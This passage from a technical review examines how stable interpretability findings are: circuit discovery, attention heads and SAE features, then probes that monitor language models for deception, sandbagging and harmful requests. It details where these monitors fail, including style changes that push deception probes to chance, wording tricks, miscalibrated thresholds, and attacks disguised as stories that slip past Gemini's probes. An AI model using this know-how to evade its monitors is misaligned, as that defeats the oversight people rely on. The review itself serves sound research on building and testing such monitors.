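If the standard deviation equals the mean, the standard error is 10% of the mean with 100 prompts and about 3% with 1,000. Connections near the cut-off can easily differ by less than this error, so which of them enter the circuit depends partly on chance.

The usual measure of agreement between two circuits is the Jaccard index, the number of connections they share divided by the number that appear in either:

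$$J(E_1, E_2) = \frac{|E_1 \cap E_2|}{|E_1 \cup E_2|}$$

Two circuits of 100 connections that share 80 have an index of 80/120, or 0.67. To reach 0.8, they would have to share 89.

Méloux and his co-authors created 100 new datasets by bootstrapping, which means drawing prompts at random from the original set and allowing repeats. They ran EAP with integrated gradients (EAP-IG) on each dataset. The Jaccard index averaged only 0.56 across three small language models and three tasks.

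Some of the circuits in this study were too small and inaccurate to support many conclusions about good circuits. In a comparison of settings on Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, the circuits for the sentences about Mary and John had between 3 and 12 connections and disagreed with the full model on at least 69% of inputs. Exchanging one connection in a circuit of seven lowers the overlap index to 0.75. The comparison still showed that the analyst's settings matter a great deal. For a task about completing years, one variant of EAP-IG produced a circuit whose overlap with the most typical circuit was only 0.09.

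Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, call this instability resampling variance and trace part of it to a flaw in EAP-IG. EAP-IG gives equal weight to the gradient at every step between the counterfactual prompt and the original. But an activation may make most of its change in only a few of the steps, and the gradients at those steps should count for more. Their alternative, CEAP, weights each gradient by how far the activation actually moved:

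$$\text{EAP-IG:}\ \ \frac{a^K - a^0}{K}\sum_{k=0}^{K-1} g^k \qquad\qquad \text{CEAP:}\ \ \sum_{k=0}^{K-1} g^k\,(a^{k+1} - a^k)$$

Here $K$ is the number of steps, $a^k$ is the activation after step $k$, and $g^k$ is the gradient at that point.

Suppose activation P moves in two steps, from 0 to 0.9 and then to 1, with gradients of 2 and 0, so it changes the output by 1.8. CEAP scores it 1.8, but EAP-IG scores it 1 × (2 + 0)/2 = 1.0. Activation Q moves from 0 to 0.5 and then to 1, with a gradient of 1.5 throughout, and both methods score it 1.5. EAP-IG therefore ranks Q above P, although P contributes more. Wu and colleagues prove that this misranking cannot occur with CEAP's measure when the contributions simply add up.

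They tested both methods on two GPT-2 models and two Pythia models. For each task, they drew four samples of 1,000 prompts from a pool of about 10,000 and compared the resulting circuits in pairs. The CEAP circuits overlapped with each other at least as much as the EAP-IG circuits did, and often more, and were similarly faithful. Both methods used 200 steps, 40 times as many as in the MIB benchmark, so an analyst with less computing time may not get the same stability. Still, variance from resampling is the easiest kind to reduce, because better scores and more prompts both lower it.

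### The same task in different words

Using more prompts doesn't reduce rephrasing variance, in which the circuit changes when the analyst words the task differently. Wu and colleagues took 1,000 subject-verb agreement prompts that followed several templates, such as "[noun] from the [noun]" and "[noun] that the [noun]", and found a separate circuit in GPT-2 small for each prompt. The circuits fell into two groups according to template, with substantial overlap within each group and almost none between them. Circuits also differed between templates on other tasks and in Pythia-160M.

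If the model handles two prompt templates differently, an average over both may describe neither. A connection that scores 1.0 on one template and 0 on the other will average 0.5 in an even mix, but 0.1 if only a tenth of the prompts use the first template. A larger sample estimates that average more precisely, but the average still depends on the mix.

Wu and colleagues conclude that a complete circuit for a task may be unattainable, because people can word a task in countless ways. In one example, they used a circuit from one sentence to push the model towards plural verbs in another, but the model moved towards singular verbs instead.

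One possible remedy is to train models with most of their weights set to zero, which makes circuits smaller and might force a model to use one circuit for every wording. When Wu and colleagues tested such models, circuits for different templates overlapped more as the number of nonzero weights fell. But circuits for different tasks also overlapped more, to a similar extent in one comparison, so the models may have been reusing their few remaining parts for several purposes.

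In their bootstrap study, Méloux and colleagues found instead that paraphrasing the prompts changed the circuits less than resampling them did, with average Jaccard indices of 0.80 and 0.56 respectively. The two results conflict less than they appear to, because the bootstrap study compared circuits averaged over whole datasets, whereas Wu and colleagues compared circuits for individual prompts. The bootstrap study also did not paraphrase the subject-verb task, where Wu and colleagues report almost no overlap.

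An analyst should therefore find a circuit for each wording separately before pooling them. For a malware detector, a wording might correspond to the sequence of system calls that a program uses to encrypt a file. If two sequences produce different circuits, a pooled circuit could leave out what the detector relies on for the rarer sequence.

### Extreme scores on single inputs

A circuit that reproduces the model well on average can still score very poorly on individual prompts, which Wu and colleagues call sample-wise variance. Their faithfulness score is the change in the circuit's output divided by the change in the full model's output, and they measure unfaithfulness, $U$, as the distance between that score and 1.

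On one prompt, $U$ was about 0.27 for a circuit of 31 connections but rose to around 80 when the circuit could include more connections, even though a larger circuit should normally be more faithful.

The main cause is division by a number close to zero. Suppose that switching from the counterfactual prompt to the original changes the full model's output measure by 0.50 and the circuit's by 0.45. The gap is 0.05, and $U$ is 0.1. If the changes on another prompt are 0.01 for the full model and 0.06 for the circuit, the gap is still 0.05, but $U$ is 5. Wu and colleagues also found that when the model's response is weak, the important contributions are spread over more connections, so a circuit of fixed size captures a smaller share of them.

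They consider this variance largely benign. A tester should look at the raw gap before deciding that a circuit has failed on an input, but she shouldn't discard inputs with weak responses. In a classifier, these may be the cases where the model barely distinguishes the right label from a wrong one, and a small disturbance could reverse the decision.

### Different circuits that work equally well

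A model can contain several circuits that perform the same task, even when the prompts don't change. Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) searched for such circuits in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*. Their method learns an on/off switch for every connection in the model, sets the switched-off connections to zero, and rewards small circuits that still give the right answers. After finding one circuit, they ran the search again with a penalty for reusing its connections.

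For the sentences about Mary and John, they found two circuits in GPT-2 that each chose the right name every time.

| | Circuit A | Circuit B |
|---|---|---|
| Connections | 1,158 | 1,289 |
| Accuracy of the circuit alone | 100% | 100% |
| Accuracy of the model without the circuit | 46.2% | 45.8% |

The circuits shared only 96 connections, a Jaccard index of 4.1%. On eight other benchmarks, pairs of circuits scored between 91% and 100% and overlapped by 5% to 11%.

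The real circuits share twice as many connections as two random sets of the same sizes would, although Chen and colleagues describe these overlaps as close to chance. Their figures imply that the model has about 32,500 connections, so the random sets would share about 46.

The last row of the table also gives reason to doubt that B is an independent alternative to A. Removing A reduces the model to guessing, although 1,193 of B's 1,289 connections remain. Either the 96 connections B shares with A are essential, or the rest of the model interferes with B once A is gone. The experiment shows that each circuit can do the task by itself when everything else is set to zero. The paper's stronger claim, that such circuits are all active as alternatives during normal operation, needs more evidence.

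Chen and colleagues also ran the search 20 times from different random starts, without the overlap penalty. The circuits averaged 987 connections and 99.95% accuracy, but only 20 connections appeared in all of them. Requiring a connection to appear in every run is a very strict test, since one with a 90% chance of appearing in each run has only a 12% chance of appearing in all 20. Counting how often each connection appears would be more informative.

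They isolated a chain of three connections from those that kept recurring, and this chain achieved 86.7% accuracy on its own. It runs from the input to the first MLP, from there to one attention head near the end of the model, and from that head to the output. Removing any one of the three from the otherwise intact model left accuracy at 99.8% or higher, but removing any two lowered it to about 31%. A tester who removed one connection at a time would therefore have rated all three as unimportant. The experiment would be worth repeating because the result is puzzling: removing one connection should already break the chain.

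The three connections seemed essential in searches that covered both word orders ("Mary and John" and "John and Mary"). When Chen and colleagues searched for circuits in each order separately, they found accurate ones that used none of the three connections. As with the templates, whether a part counts as essential depends on which inputs the analyst groups together.

The overlap between circuits also depends on what the circuit is meant to reproduce. With another search method, Edge Pruning, the lowest overlap was 0.06 when the search rewarded only the right answer, and 0.34 when it rewarded matching the model's probabilities for every possible next word. Some of the variety in circuits therefore comes from a loose definition of success.

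The scores that analysts use to call two circuits "equally faithful" are unreliable. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* compared pairs of equally large circuits from four discovery methods. In 13% to 24% of the pairs, the circuit with the higher faithfulness score reproduced the model's answers less well on new prompts. A separate test used deliberately altered circuits for the task about years. The worse circuit scored higher in 4% of pairs when the researchers replaced the missing activations with values from other prompts, and in 53% when they used zeros. Because the researchers also used values from other prompts to judge which circuit was better, zeros probably look somewhat worse in this test than they are.

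### Whether a unique explanation exists

Better methods and more data would remove some of this disagreement, but perhaps not all of it. A mechanism is identifiable if the evidence could in principle single it out. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) tested whether mechanisms are identifiable in networks small enough for them to list every candidate explanation. The networks computed Boolean functions, which turn true-or-false inputs into a true-or-false output.

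One such function is exclusive-or, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. A network could compute it by checking that at least one input is true and that they are not both true. It could instead check whether the first is true without the second, or the second without the first. Both algorithms give the same output for all four combinations of inputs, so testing outputs cannot distinguish them.

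Researchers hope to distinguish such algorithms by changing the network's intermediate values, but Méloux and colleagues found that this was not enough. Several circuits could reproduce one network's behaviour, and one circuit could have several interpretations. Several algorithms also passed the causal tests on the same network, and a single algorithm could match different parts of the network. Because Méloux and colleagues had enumerated all the candidates, a better search would not have singled out one explanation.

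These networks were tiny, and the proof by enumeration does not extend to a language model. If the mechanisms of larger models were not identifiable, one would expect their circuits to be unstable, but this instability could also result from too few prompts or from errors in the approximations. Méloux and colleagues make this distinction explicitly in their later variance study.

Because more than one circuit can account for a behaviour, someone testing robustness cannot conclude that she has found the only mechanism behind ransomware detection, or that the parts of the model outside her circuit don't matter. An engineer cannot assume that disabling one circuit removes the behaviour, and monitoring only one circuit may miss the behaviour when other parts produce it.

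Direct measurements of damage are much less affected. If silencing 92 chosen neurons halves the ransomware score and silencing 92 random ones barely changes it, the model depends on the chosen neurons under those conditions. Another group of neurons might have the same effect, but that would not make the model less fragile.

Evidence that a model is robust is easier to overturn, since the ranking may have missed a critical group. Testers claiming robustness should therefore repeat the experiment with several rankings or circuits and report both the worst and average results.

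### Attention heads in retrained models

Comparing a model with its refit is harder than comparing two analyses of one model, because the numbering of heads, like that of neurons, is arbitrary in each training run. Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, avoid this problem by comparing what the heads attend to. They give the same prompts to every refit and record each head's table of attention weights. For a head $i$ in one refit, $m$, they look for the most similar head in the same layer of each other refit:

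$$S_i = \frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{n \neq m}\ \max_{j}\ \frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{p \in P} \cos\big(A_i^{m}(p),\, A_j^{n}(p)\big)$$

$A_i^m(p)$ is the head's attention table on prompt $p$, flattened into a vector. The score is the cosine similarity between two tables, averaged over the set of prompts $P$. The method then takes the best match in each of the other $N - 1$ refits and averages their scores.

Suppose a layer has two heads and we run it on one three-token prompt. In the original model, head 1 always attends to the previous token and head 2 always attends to the current one. The first token has nothing before it, so in both heads it can only attend to itself. Head 1's attention matrix then has the rows (1, 0, 0), (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0), and head 2's has the rows (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1). Only the first rows match, so the cosine similarity between the two matrices is 1/3.

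Refit B has the same two heads in the opposite order. Refit C has a head that always attends to the first token and a head that attends to the previous token.

| Head in the original model | B, head 1 (current) | B, head 2 (previous) | C, head 1 (first) | C, head 2 (previous) | Stability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (previous) | 0.33 | 1.00 | 0.67 | 1.00 | (1.00 + 1.00)/2 = 1.00 |
| 2 (current) | 1.00 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | (1.00 + 0.33)/2 = 0.67 |

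The swapped order in B does not lower the score, because the score uses the best match. Head 2 has no real counterpart in C, but it still gets 0.33 there because of the forced first row. The average for the layer is 0.83.

Bali and colleagues applied this score to 26 configurations of GPT-like models, which differed in depth, number of heads, optimiser and whether they had MLPs. They trained each configuration with two, four or eight layers 50 times, and each of two versions of the 12-layer GPT-2 small five times. With 1,210 trained models, the study is unusually thorough, although the largest model has only 124 million parameters.

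Heads in the middle layers were the least stable. In one eight-layer model, average stability was 1.0 in the first layer and about 0.70 in the fifth. The dip was larger in models with more layers. Letting a head match a head in any layer of the other refit raised the scores slightly but did not change the pattern.

Without a baseline, we can't judge whether 0.70 is high or low. Heads in the early and late layers also resembled their neighbours within the same model more closely, so a good match in a refit was easier to find. Stability fell sharply as prompts grew from 5 to 50 tokens, which Bali and colleagues attribute to more varied interactions between tokens. Part of the fall may come from how similarity is calculated. If two heads each put all their weight on one token in each row and agree only on the first row, their similarity is 0.2 for 5 tokens and 0.02 for 50.

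Bali and colleagues also compared Adam, a standard optimiser, with AdamW, a version that steadily shrinks the model's weights during training. AdamW clearly improved head stability in the models with 8 or 12 layers and in all the models without MLPs, and had almost no effect on how well the models predicted text. A firm that trains its own classifier could therefore use AdamW to make its internal analyses more repeatable with little loss in performance.

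A tester who analyzes only the stable heads may miss important ones. When Bali and colleagues silenced heads one at a time, the less stable heads tended to matter more in the later layers, though the correlations were small and noisy.

The residual stream was consistently steadier than the heads that write to it. Bali and colleagues measured the stream's stability with centred kernel alignment (CKA), which compares how two models arrange the same inputs relative to one another. CKA and the head score are different measures, so the gap between them does not show how much steadier the stream is. CKA is also unaffected by rotations, so two refits can score a perfect 1 even if a probe trained on one fails on the other. Still, the result suggests that refits represent similar distinctions between inputs but divide the computation differently among their heads.

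### Neurons and SAE features

Single neurons recur even less often than heads. An early study, *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* by Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), compared five GPT-2 models trained from different random starts. Across 100 million tokens, only 1% to 5% of neurons consistently had a counterpart that activated on the same inputs. These neurons usually had clear interpretations, so researchers who focus on the neurons that are easiest to describe may overestimate how much retrained models have in common.

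Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) add another source of variation, because the analyst trains them too. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) kept the language model fixed and changed only the SAE's random initialization. With SAEs of about 131,000 features on one part of Llama 3 8B, only 30% of the features were shared between runs. A feature that is missing from one SAE may therefore still be present in the model's activations. If a safety claim depends on a particular SAE feature, the analyst should train several SAEs and check that a feature with nearly the same direction and effect appears in each.

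These results also affect how to interpret comparisons between architectures. The *SYNAPSE* study damaged one trained copy each of BERT, BigBird, DistilBERT and Longformer. Their damage curves differed, but nobody knows how much the curves would differ between two retrained copies of BigBird. Until someone measures this, we cannot safely attribute the differences to the architectures.

### How many samples and refits to use

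For circuits, Méloux and colleagues recommend at least 100 bootstrap samples and tentatively suggest an average Jaccard index above 0.8 as the minimum for calling a circuit stable. Bootstrapping takes little extra computing with EAP and related methods, because each connection's score is an average over prompts. The analyst can compute and store the scores for every prompt once, then average a different selection for each sample. For 1,000 prompts and 32,500 connections, the scores take up about 130 megabytes. Methods that learn which connections to keep have to repeat the whole search for each sample.

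The same shortcut works for damage curves if the tester records whether the model was right on each item at each level of damage. She can then resample the items without running the model again. Bootstrapping cannot reveal problems with a kind of input that the original sample lacks, so she should also collect a second sample if she can.

Retraining a model takes much more compute than drawing a new sample, and a few retrained models can support only a modest claim. If a finding holds in all $n$ retrained models, a failure rate as high as $1 - 0.05^{1/n}$ would still produce that result 5% of the time.

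| Refits, all of which show the finding | Failure rate that they cannot rule out |
|---|---|
| 3 | 63% |
| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 50 | 6% |

Five refits are enough to expose a finding that usually fails to recur, but establishing that a finding nearly always recurs would take closer to the 50 that Bali and colleagues trained of their smaller models. The tester should run the whole analysis on each refit, including the ranking and the random controls, and report both the average damage and its range.

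Developers often train a large model only once, so no retrained version exists for comparison. If the model is a classifier built on a ready-made language model, as in the malware example, the owner can repeat only the final stage of training with new random seeds. This takes relatively little compute and shows whether the finding is likely to hold after a routine update. However, the copies all start from the same original weights, so their results will probably be more alike than those of fully retrained models.

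Testers can use public collections of retrained models instead of retraining their own. Bali and colleagues have released the weights of their models, and they also mention PolyPythias and MultiBERTs, which contain retrained versions of Pythia and BERT. A tester could run her ranking method on several MultiBERTs models and check whether it finds similar groups of neurons in each. Similar groups would support the method, but they would be only indirect evidence about her own BERT model. If the groups differ, she has good reason to distrust a single ranking from that model.

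Some decisions don't require repeating the analysis on retrained models. For example, a hospital that uses one fixed set of weights can act on a weakness in that model even if no retrained version would have it. The hospital should describe the weakness as a property of the version it tested.

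## Testing the finding on new data for the same task

New samples from one source show how much an analysis's results vary by chance, but they all share that source's peculiarities. Testing whether a finding holds for the task in general requires data collected or written in a different way. Most of the evidence on this comes from probes that monitor language models for deception or harmful requests. Developers hope to use such probes to flag these cases with little compute, and Google already does so in its Gemini models.

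### Holding out whole datasets

Testers often pool all their examples, shuffle them, and keep a fifth for the test. Each test example then closely resembles some of the training examples, perhaps because they come from the same template or hospital, and a probe can score well by recognising the resemblance. In a stricter test, the tester trains the probe on all the datasets but one, tests it on the one left out, and repeats this until each dataset has been left out once.

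*Latent Undertow* (2026) reports such a test with 29 datasets, using probes that classify the intent of prompts to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Performance was measured by the area under the ROC curve (AUROC, called AUC in the X-ray study), where a perfect ranking scores 1 and guessing scores 0.5. The probes reached 0.998 on familiar data, and the best design averaged 0.918 on held-out datasets that contained both classes. The probes also failed completely on some datasets, including one on which every design classified fewer than 3% of the examples correctly.

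Averaging AUROC across datasets can also hide the fact that scores aren't comparable between them. One design averaged 0.844 within the held-out datasets but only 0.747 when the researchers pooled them. For example, harmless prompts might score 0.1 and harmful ones 0.3 in dataset A, but 0.6 and 0.8 in dataset B. AUROC is 1 within each dataset, but 0.75 in an even mix of the two, because the harmful prompts in A score below the harmless ones in B. For the same reason, no single alarm threshold would work for both datasets.

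### Varying topic, style and source separately

A low score on a held-out dataset doesn't show what caused it, because a new dataset usually differs in topic, style and source at once. A tester should therefore also build test sets that change one of these at a time. With medical notes, she could keep the hospital and change the disease, rewrite the same notes in another style, or keep the disease and take notes from another hospital.

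A good result on one kind of change in the data is weak evidence of how a finding will hold up under other kinds. In *Rift* (2026), a probe trained on a small Qwen model to recognise lies about one subject, such as history, also detected lies about geography and science with an AUROC of 1.0. But all the lies followed the same template, so the probe may have learned the template, as the paper acknowledges.

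*Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) tested five deception probes on two held-out datasets. Four scored above 0.95 on the first, but the best score on the second was 0.706. In the training data and the first test set, the honest and deceptive examples contained identical answers and differed only in the instructions before them. In the second test set, the answers themselves were deceptive. The paper suggests that this difference may explain the gap in scores, which testing on the first dataset alone would not have revealed.

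### Fixing the alarm threshold in advance

AUROC measures how well a probe ranks examples and needs no threshold, but using the probe as an alarm requires one. If a tester chooses that threshold after seeing the test scores, the probe will look better than it is. The tester should set it on separate calibration data, then report how many true cases the probe catches and how many false alarms it raises on the test data.

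Even a small false-alarm rate matters when true cases are rare. If a share $\pi$ of cases are true, the probe catches a share $s$ of them, and it raises an alarm on a share $f$ of the others, then

$$\text{share of alarms that are correct} = \frac{\pi s}{\pi s + (1-\pi) f}$$

Suppose 1 case in 1,000 is true and the probe catches 90% of them. For 100,000 cases, the results would be:

| | False-alarm rate of 1% | False-alarm rate of 10% |
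|---|---|---|
| Correct alarms | 90 | 90 |
| False alarms | 999 | 9,990 |
| Share of alarms that are correct | 8.3% | 0.9% |

The probe still catches the same 90 cases, but the staff now have to review about 112 alarms, instead of 12, to find each one.

A threshold can fire more or less often on new data than it was set to. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026) describes a monitor for language-model agents with a threshold meant to keep false alarms at or below 10%. On the test data, it raised 14 false alarms in 75 harmless cases, or 18.67%. The paper puts the probability of at least that many by chance at about 0.2%. In *Mitigating Memorization Where It Happens* (2026), a probe with a threshold set to fire on 10% of general text fired on 3.8% of number-heavy answers and 12.7% of chat instructions. *Beyond AUROC* (2026) uses the term calibration transfer for a threshold's ability to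 keep its false-alarm rate on new harmless data, and warns that curated prompts can differ substantially from what real users write.

The calibration set must also be large enough. If a tester sets the threshold at the highest score among $n$ independent harmless cases, the probability that the true false-alarm rate exceeds $f$ is $(1-f)^n$. To be 95% confident that the rate is at most $f$, the tester needs 29 cases for a limit of 10%, 59 for 5%, and 299 for 1%. *Distribution-free false-alarm calibration and chance-corrected spatial evaluation for industrial anomaly detection* (2026) notes that 150 normal images are too few to guarantee a 1% rate with that confidence, and that related images, such as those from one production batch, do not count as independent cases. Even a large calibration set does not protect against a later change in the data.

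### Deception probes and changes of style

The most detailed test of deception probes under distribution shift is Kumar's (2026) *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, which used Google's open Gemma 3 models with 1, 4, 12 and 27 billion parameters. Kumar asked each model 1,000 factual questions twice, once with an instruction to answer honestly and once with an instruction to answer falsely. He trained a linear probe to distinguish the two conditions using the activation at the last token of each answer. He then had the models answer in eight other styles, including those of a pirate, a robot and a sarcastic speaker.

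| Model | AUROC in the ordinary style | Mean over eight styles | Worst style |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1B | 0.999 | 0.652 | 0.499 (pirate) |
| 4B | 0.998 | 0.759 | 0.542 (robotic) |
| 12B | 0.999 | 0.609 | 0.566 (sarcastic) |
| 27B | 1.000 | 0.485 | 0.429 (robotic) |

The probe on the largest model did no better than guessing. Kumar attributes this to the larger models following style instructions better, which overwrites the cues the probe had learned.

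Kumar then trained new probes for the 4B and 27B models on ordinary answers and four of the styles. On the four unseen styles, the probes' mean AUROCs were 0.979 and 0.983, respectively. He concludes that the fragility came from narrow training data, not model size.

His own figures suggest another cause as well. The second experiment read the 27B model at layer 34, whereas the first had read it at layer 27. Kumar also tested an ordinary probe, without the varied training, in the second experiment. These are the averages for the four unseen styles:

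| Probe | 4B | 27B |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary probe, first experiment | 0.778 | 0.485 |
| Ordinary probe, second experiment | 0.916 | 0.921 |
| Probe with varied training | 0.979 | 0.983 |

For the 27B model, the ordinary probe at the new layer already showed 0.436 of the total gain of 0.498, and varied training added only 0.062. The ordinary probe also improved at 4B, although Kumar mentions a change of layer only for 27B. The varied data may still have contributed to the 0.436 gain, because he chose the new layer while training on them. A tester with examples in several styles should therefore use them both to choose the layer and to train the probe, and should report the ordinary probe's result at the same layer for comparison.

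### Four explanations of what the probes detect

Before collecting data, Kumar wrote down four hypotheses about how the models represent deception and what each would predict.

| Hypothesis | A main prediction | Result | Kumar's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| A single direction | A probe for one kind of deception scores at least 0.90 on the others | Scores as low as 0.147 | Rejected |
| A subspace of several directions | Some directions vary more than chance would produce | None did, but probes with five directions scored above 0.90 | Weakly supported |
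| A cone, where a direction indicates deception but its opposite does not | The differences between deceptive and honest activations are lopsided | No meaningful test without significant directions | Inconclusive |
| A by-product of entropy | Probe scores and entropy correlate above 0.8 | 0.454 at most | Rejected |

These probes do not appear to detect lying just by picking up uncertainty that lying might cause in the model. Removing the effect of entropy, which measures how evenly a model spreads its probability over the possible next tokens, lowered AUROC by at most 0.004 in each of the 12 combinations of model and dataset.

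The case against a single universal direction is also good. Kumar used three kinds of deception: lies on instruction, role play, and answers that contradicted the model's own apparent belief. In the 27B model, the probe for lies on instruction scored 0.460 on role play and 0.147 on contradicted beliefs. Retraining the probes at the layer that suited the target dataset didn't help on average. Reversing the probe's output would have turned the 0.147 into 0.853, so the information was present, but nobody could have known to reverse it without labels from the new dataset.

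Kumar's other argument against a single direction is weaker. He trained probes on only the direction along which the activations varied most, and they scored between 0.61 and 0.80. But that direction need not be the one that separates lies from honest answers. His near-perfect probes on ordinary answers each used a single direction, $w$, because a linear probe computes $w^\top h + b$.

The test for significant directions has a more basic flaw. It compares the variation in the difference vectors $d$, each a deceptive activation minus an honest one, with the variation after randomly flipping their signs. But flipping a vector's sign doesn't change its contribution to the total variation, since $(-d)(-d)^\top = dd^\top$. The test could therefore hardly have found a significant direction even if one existed, so its negative result is little evidence for or against the subspace or cone hypotheses.

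A further result makes it doubtful that these probes detect lying at all. In 29% to 41% of the examples labelled deceptive, the model may not have lied, because it gave the correct answer despite its instructions. The probes detected these examples as well as the successful lies, with AUROCs of 0.999 and 0.998 at 4B. They apparently detect that the model has been instructed to deceive. That could be useful for detecting malicious instructions, but it is poor evidence that the probes would notice a model that deceives without being told to.

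Other work also points to the training data. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) compares eight earlier linear probes and treats this mainly as a comparison of training sets, because the probes differ most in their training data. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) collects cases in which a probe failed even though a linear classifier could still recover the information from the activations. A failed probe is therefore a reason to try different training data before concluding that the model lacks the information.

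### Probes that respond to wording

Probes for harmful requests have similar problems. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, trained probes on seven open models with between 4 and 72 billion parameters. Accuracy was above 98% on new examples from the training datasets. On two unseen collections of harmful requests, HarmBench and AdvBench, no probe caught more than 43.4%. At its threshold, one probe on Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct classified almost everything as harmless, catching only 0.5% and 0.4% of the harmful requests while correctly accepting 94.6% of an unseen set of harmless ones.

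That failure could mean that the probe no longer ranks harmful requests above harmless ones, or that it still ranks them correctly but needs a lower threshold. Accuracy alone can't distinguish the two, so a tester should also report AUROC.

Wang and colleagues ran three further experiments to find out what the probes had learned:

- They trained a simple word-counting classifier on the same datasets. Its accuracy was usually above 95%, so the datasets are easy to separate by vocabulary alone. This doesn't prove that the probes used vocabulary.
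- They replaced the harmful content of requests but kept the sentence structure, turning "How to make a bomb" into "How to make a bread". The probes still classified 63% to 92% of the harmless versions as malicious. When the researchers reworded these requests, accuracy rose again to between 83% and 100%.
- They tested harmless questions with alarming words, such as how to "kill" a Python process. Here the false-alarm rate was 40% to 80%.

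The second experiment is the most convincing because it changes the content while keeping the form. Three of the models were asked directly whether a request was harmful, and they answered correctly at least 96.5% of the time. The models could evidently distinguish the requests, but the probes had learned an easier rule that worked on the training data. A next step would be to add harmless requests with the same sentence structure to the training set, then test on forms it does not contain.

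### Selecting directions that carry over

For testers who cannot obtain varied training data, two studies propose restricting the probe to a few directions in activation space, to try to exclude directions that reflect only the style of the training set.

In *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, Yoo and Skapars (2026) trained probes on role-play deception in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They computed the principal components of the training activations, which are directions ordered by how much the activations vary along them, and kept the first 100. For each component, they gave a language model the eight examples with the highest values and the eight with the lowest, and had it describe the contrast and rate how well that contrast would generalise. They then trained a new probe on the 19 components that received the top rating twice.

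For comparison, the researchers also searched for the best components using labels from the new datasets. This search estimates what a perfect selection could achieve, but a tester without those labels could not run it.

| New dataset | Ordinary probe | Components chosen by the language model | Components chosen with labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports that conceal insider trading | 0.706 | 0.881 | 0.929 |
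| Sandbagging (deliberately doing badly on a test) | 0.606 | 0.662 | 0.832 |

The method closed 78% of the gap in the first case and 25% in the second. On a third dataset, the ordinary probe already scored 0.874, which left little room for improvement. The 19 components with the most variation did much worse than the selected ones on both datasets in the table, so reducing the number of directions was not enough. A probe that scores 0.662 would still be poor at detecting sandbagging. The study also covers only one model and one training dataset.

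In *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?*, Mahadik and Skapars (2026) chose the directions before looking at any of the labelled datasets. They had Llama 3.2-3B answer the same questions as eight deceptive characters, such as a spin doctor, and seven honest ones, such as a fact checker. They averaged the activations for each character and computed the principal components of these averages. A probe then received only an example's position along the first three components, not its full activation vector. They did the same for sycophancy, the tendency to agree with or flatter the user.

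Across five deception and five sycophancy datasets, this improved results in most cases where a probe was trained on one dataset and tested on another. The gains were largest where ordinary probes had done worst. Results got worse for some pairs of datasets where ordinary probes had done well, and for some probes tested on the dataset they were trained on. Mahadik and Skapars chart the gains but give no average in the text, which makes the gains hard to compare with those from component selection.

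Many of the individual gains are also uncertain because the test sets are small. The smallest has 22 examples, half from each class, so an AUROC of 0.80 would have a standard error of about 0.10. Both studies involve Skapars, and neither remedy has strong independent support yet. A tester who can collect more varied data should try that first. If she can't, she could try component selection, which has the clearer evidence, but she would still need to check the false-alarm rate on new data.

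### What deployment in Gemini required

In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) built probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks. They worked mostly on Gemini 2.5 Flash, and their findings informed the probes that Google now runs in Gemini. No prompt appeared in more than one of the training, validation and test sets, and every test set contained a different kind of prompt from the training and validation sets. For example, the test set of ordinary harmless requests contained only coding questions, while the matching validation set had none.

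They chose each threshold on the validation data by minimising a weighted sum of errors. False alarms on ordinary requests had a weight of 50, missed attacks 5, and false alarms on harmless security questions 2. These weights reflect how rare real attacks are, and a hospital concerned mainly with missed cancers would choose different ones.

The hardest change was from short inputs to very long ones, which averaged more than 900,000 tokens in the harmless test set. A standard linear probe averages its score over all tokens. If an attack takes up 100 of 900,000 tokens, and each of those scores 10 while the rest score 0, the average is only about 0.001. Using the highest score instead would catch the attack, but any single harmless token could then cause a false positive. If each harmless token had an independent one-in-a-million chance of scoring above the threshold, the probe would flag about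 59% of harmless inputs with 900,000 tokens.

The team chose a design that computes a weighted average over each window of ten tokens and takes the highest average. This reduces the effect of a single unusual token, but a short attack still stands out.

| Classifier | False alarms, short inputs | False alarms, long inputs | Missed short attacks | Missed long attacks | Missed attacks disguised as stories |
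|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average over all tokens | 1.05% | 0.5% | 13.69% | 99.13% | 47.56% |
| Linear probe, highest moving average | 1.01% | 13.55% | 11.37% | 1.73% | 14.15% |
| Selected probe | 0.7% | 1.23% | 8.58% | 3.03% | 42.46% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, asked directly | 0.3% | 0.7% | 8.58% | 6.06% | 20.65% |

The second row is close to the earlier false-alarm example. If 1 request in 1,000 were an attack, about 8% of this probe's alarms would be correct on short inputs and 0.7% on long ones. The probe catches a larger share of the long attacks than of the short ones, so a tester who measured only missed attacks would have thought it had improved.

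Training on long inputs also worked, but it took 22 times the resources of training on short ones. The probe's design mattered much more than its random start. Training each probe from 100 random starts and keeping the best on validation data reduced the test error measure by 0.008 on average, while the best design scored 0.039 lower on that measure than the average-based linear probe.

A probe can also leave difficult cases to a slower classifier. Kramár and colleagues used the probe's result when its score was very high or very low and sent the rest, about 8% of requests, to Gemini 2.5 Flash. This combination had a lower error than either classifier alone, although the uncertainty was large. They also report that combining a probe with Flash can beat Flash alone at roughly one fiftieth of its cost. Attackers who adapt their requests remain a serious problem, as the last column of the table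 shows, and the researchers say their methods do not significantly reduce the success of such attacks.

### Circuits on variants of one task

Circuits can also depend on the data an analyst used to find them, and the circuit for a task may change when the task is reworded. A tester can check how much this matters by measuring how well the circuit from one version of a task reproduces the model's behaviour on another.

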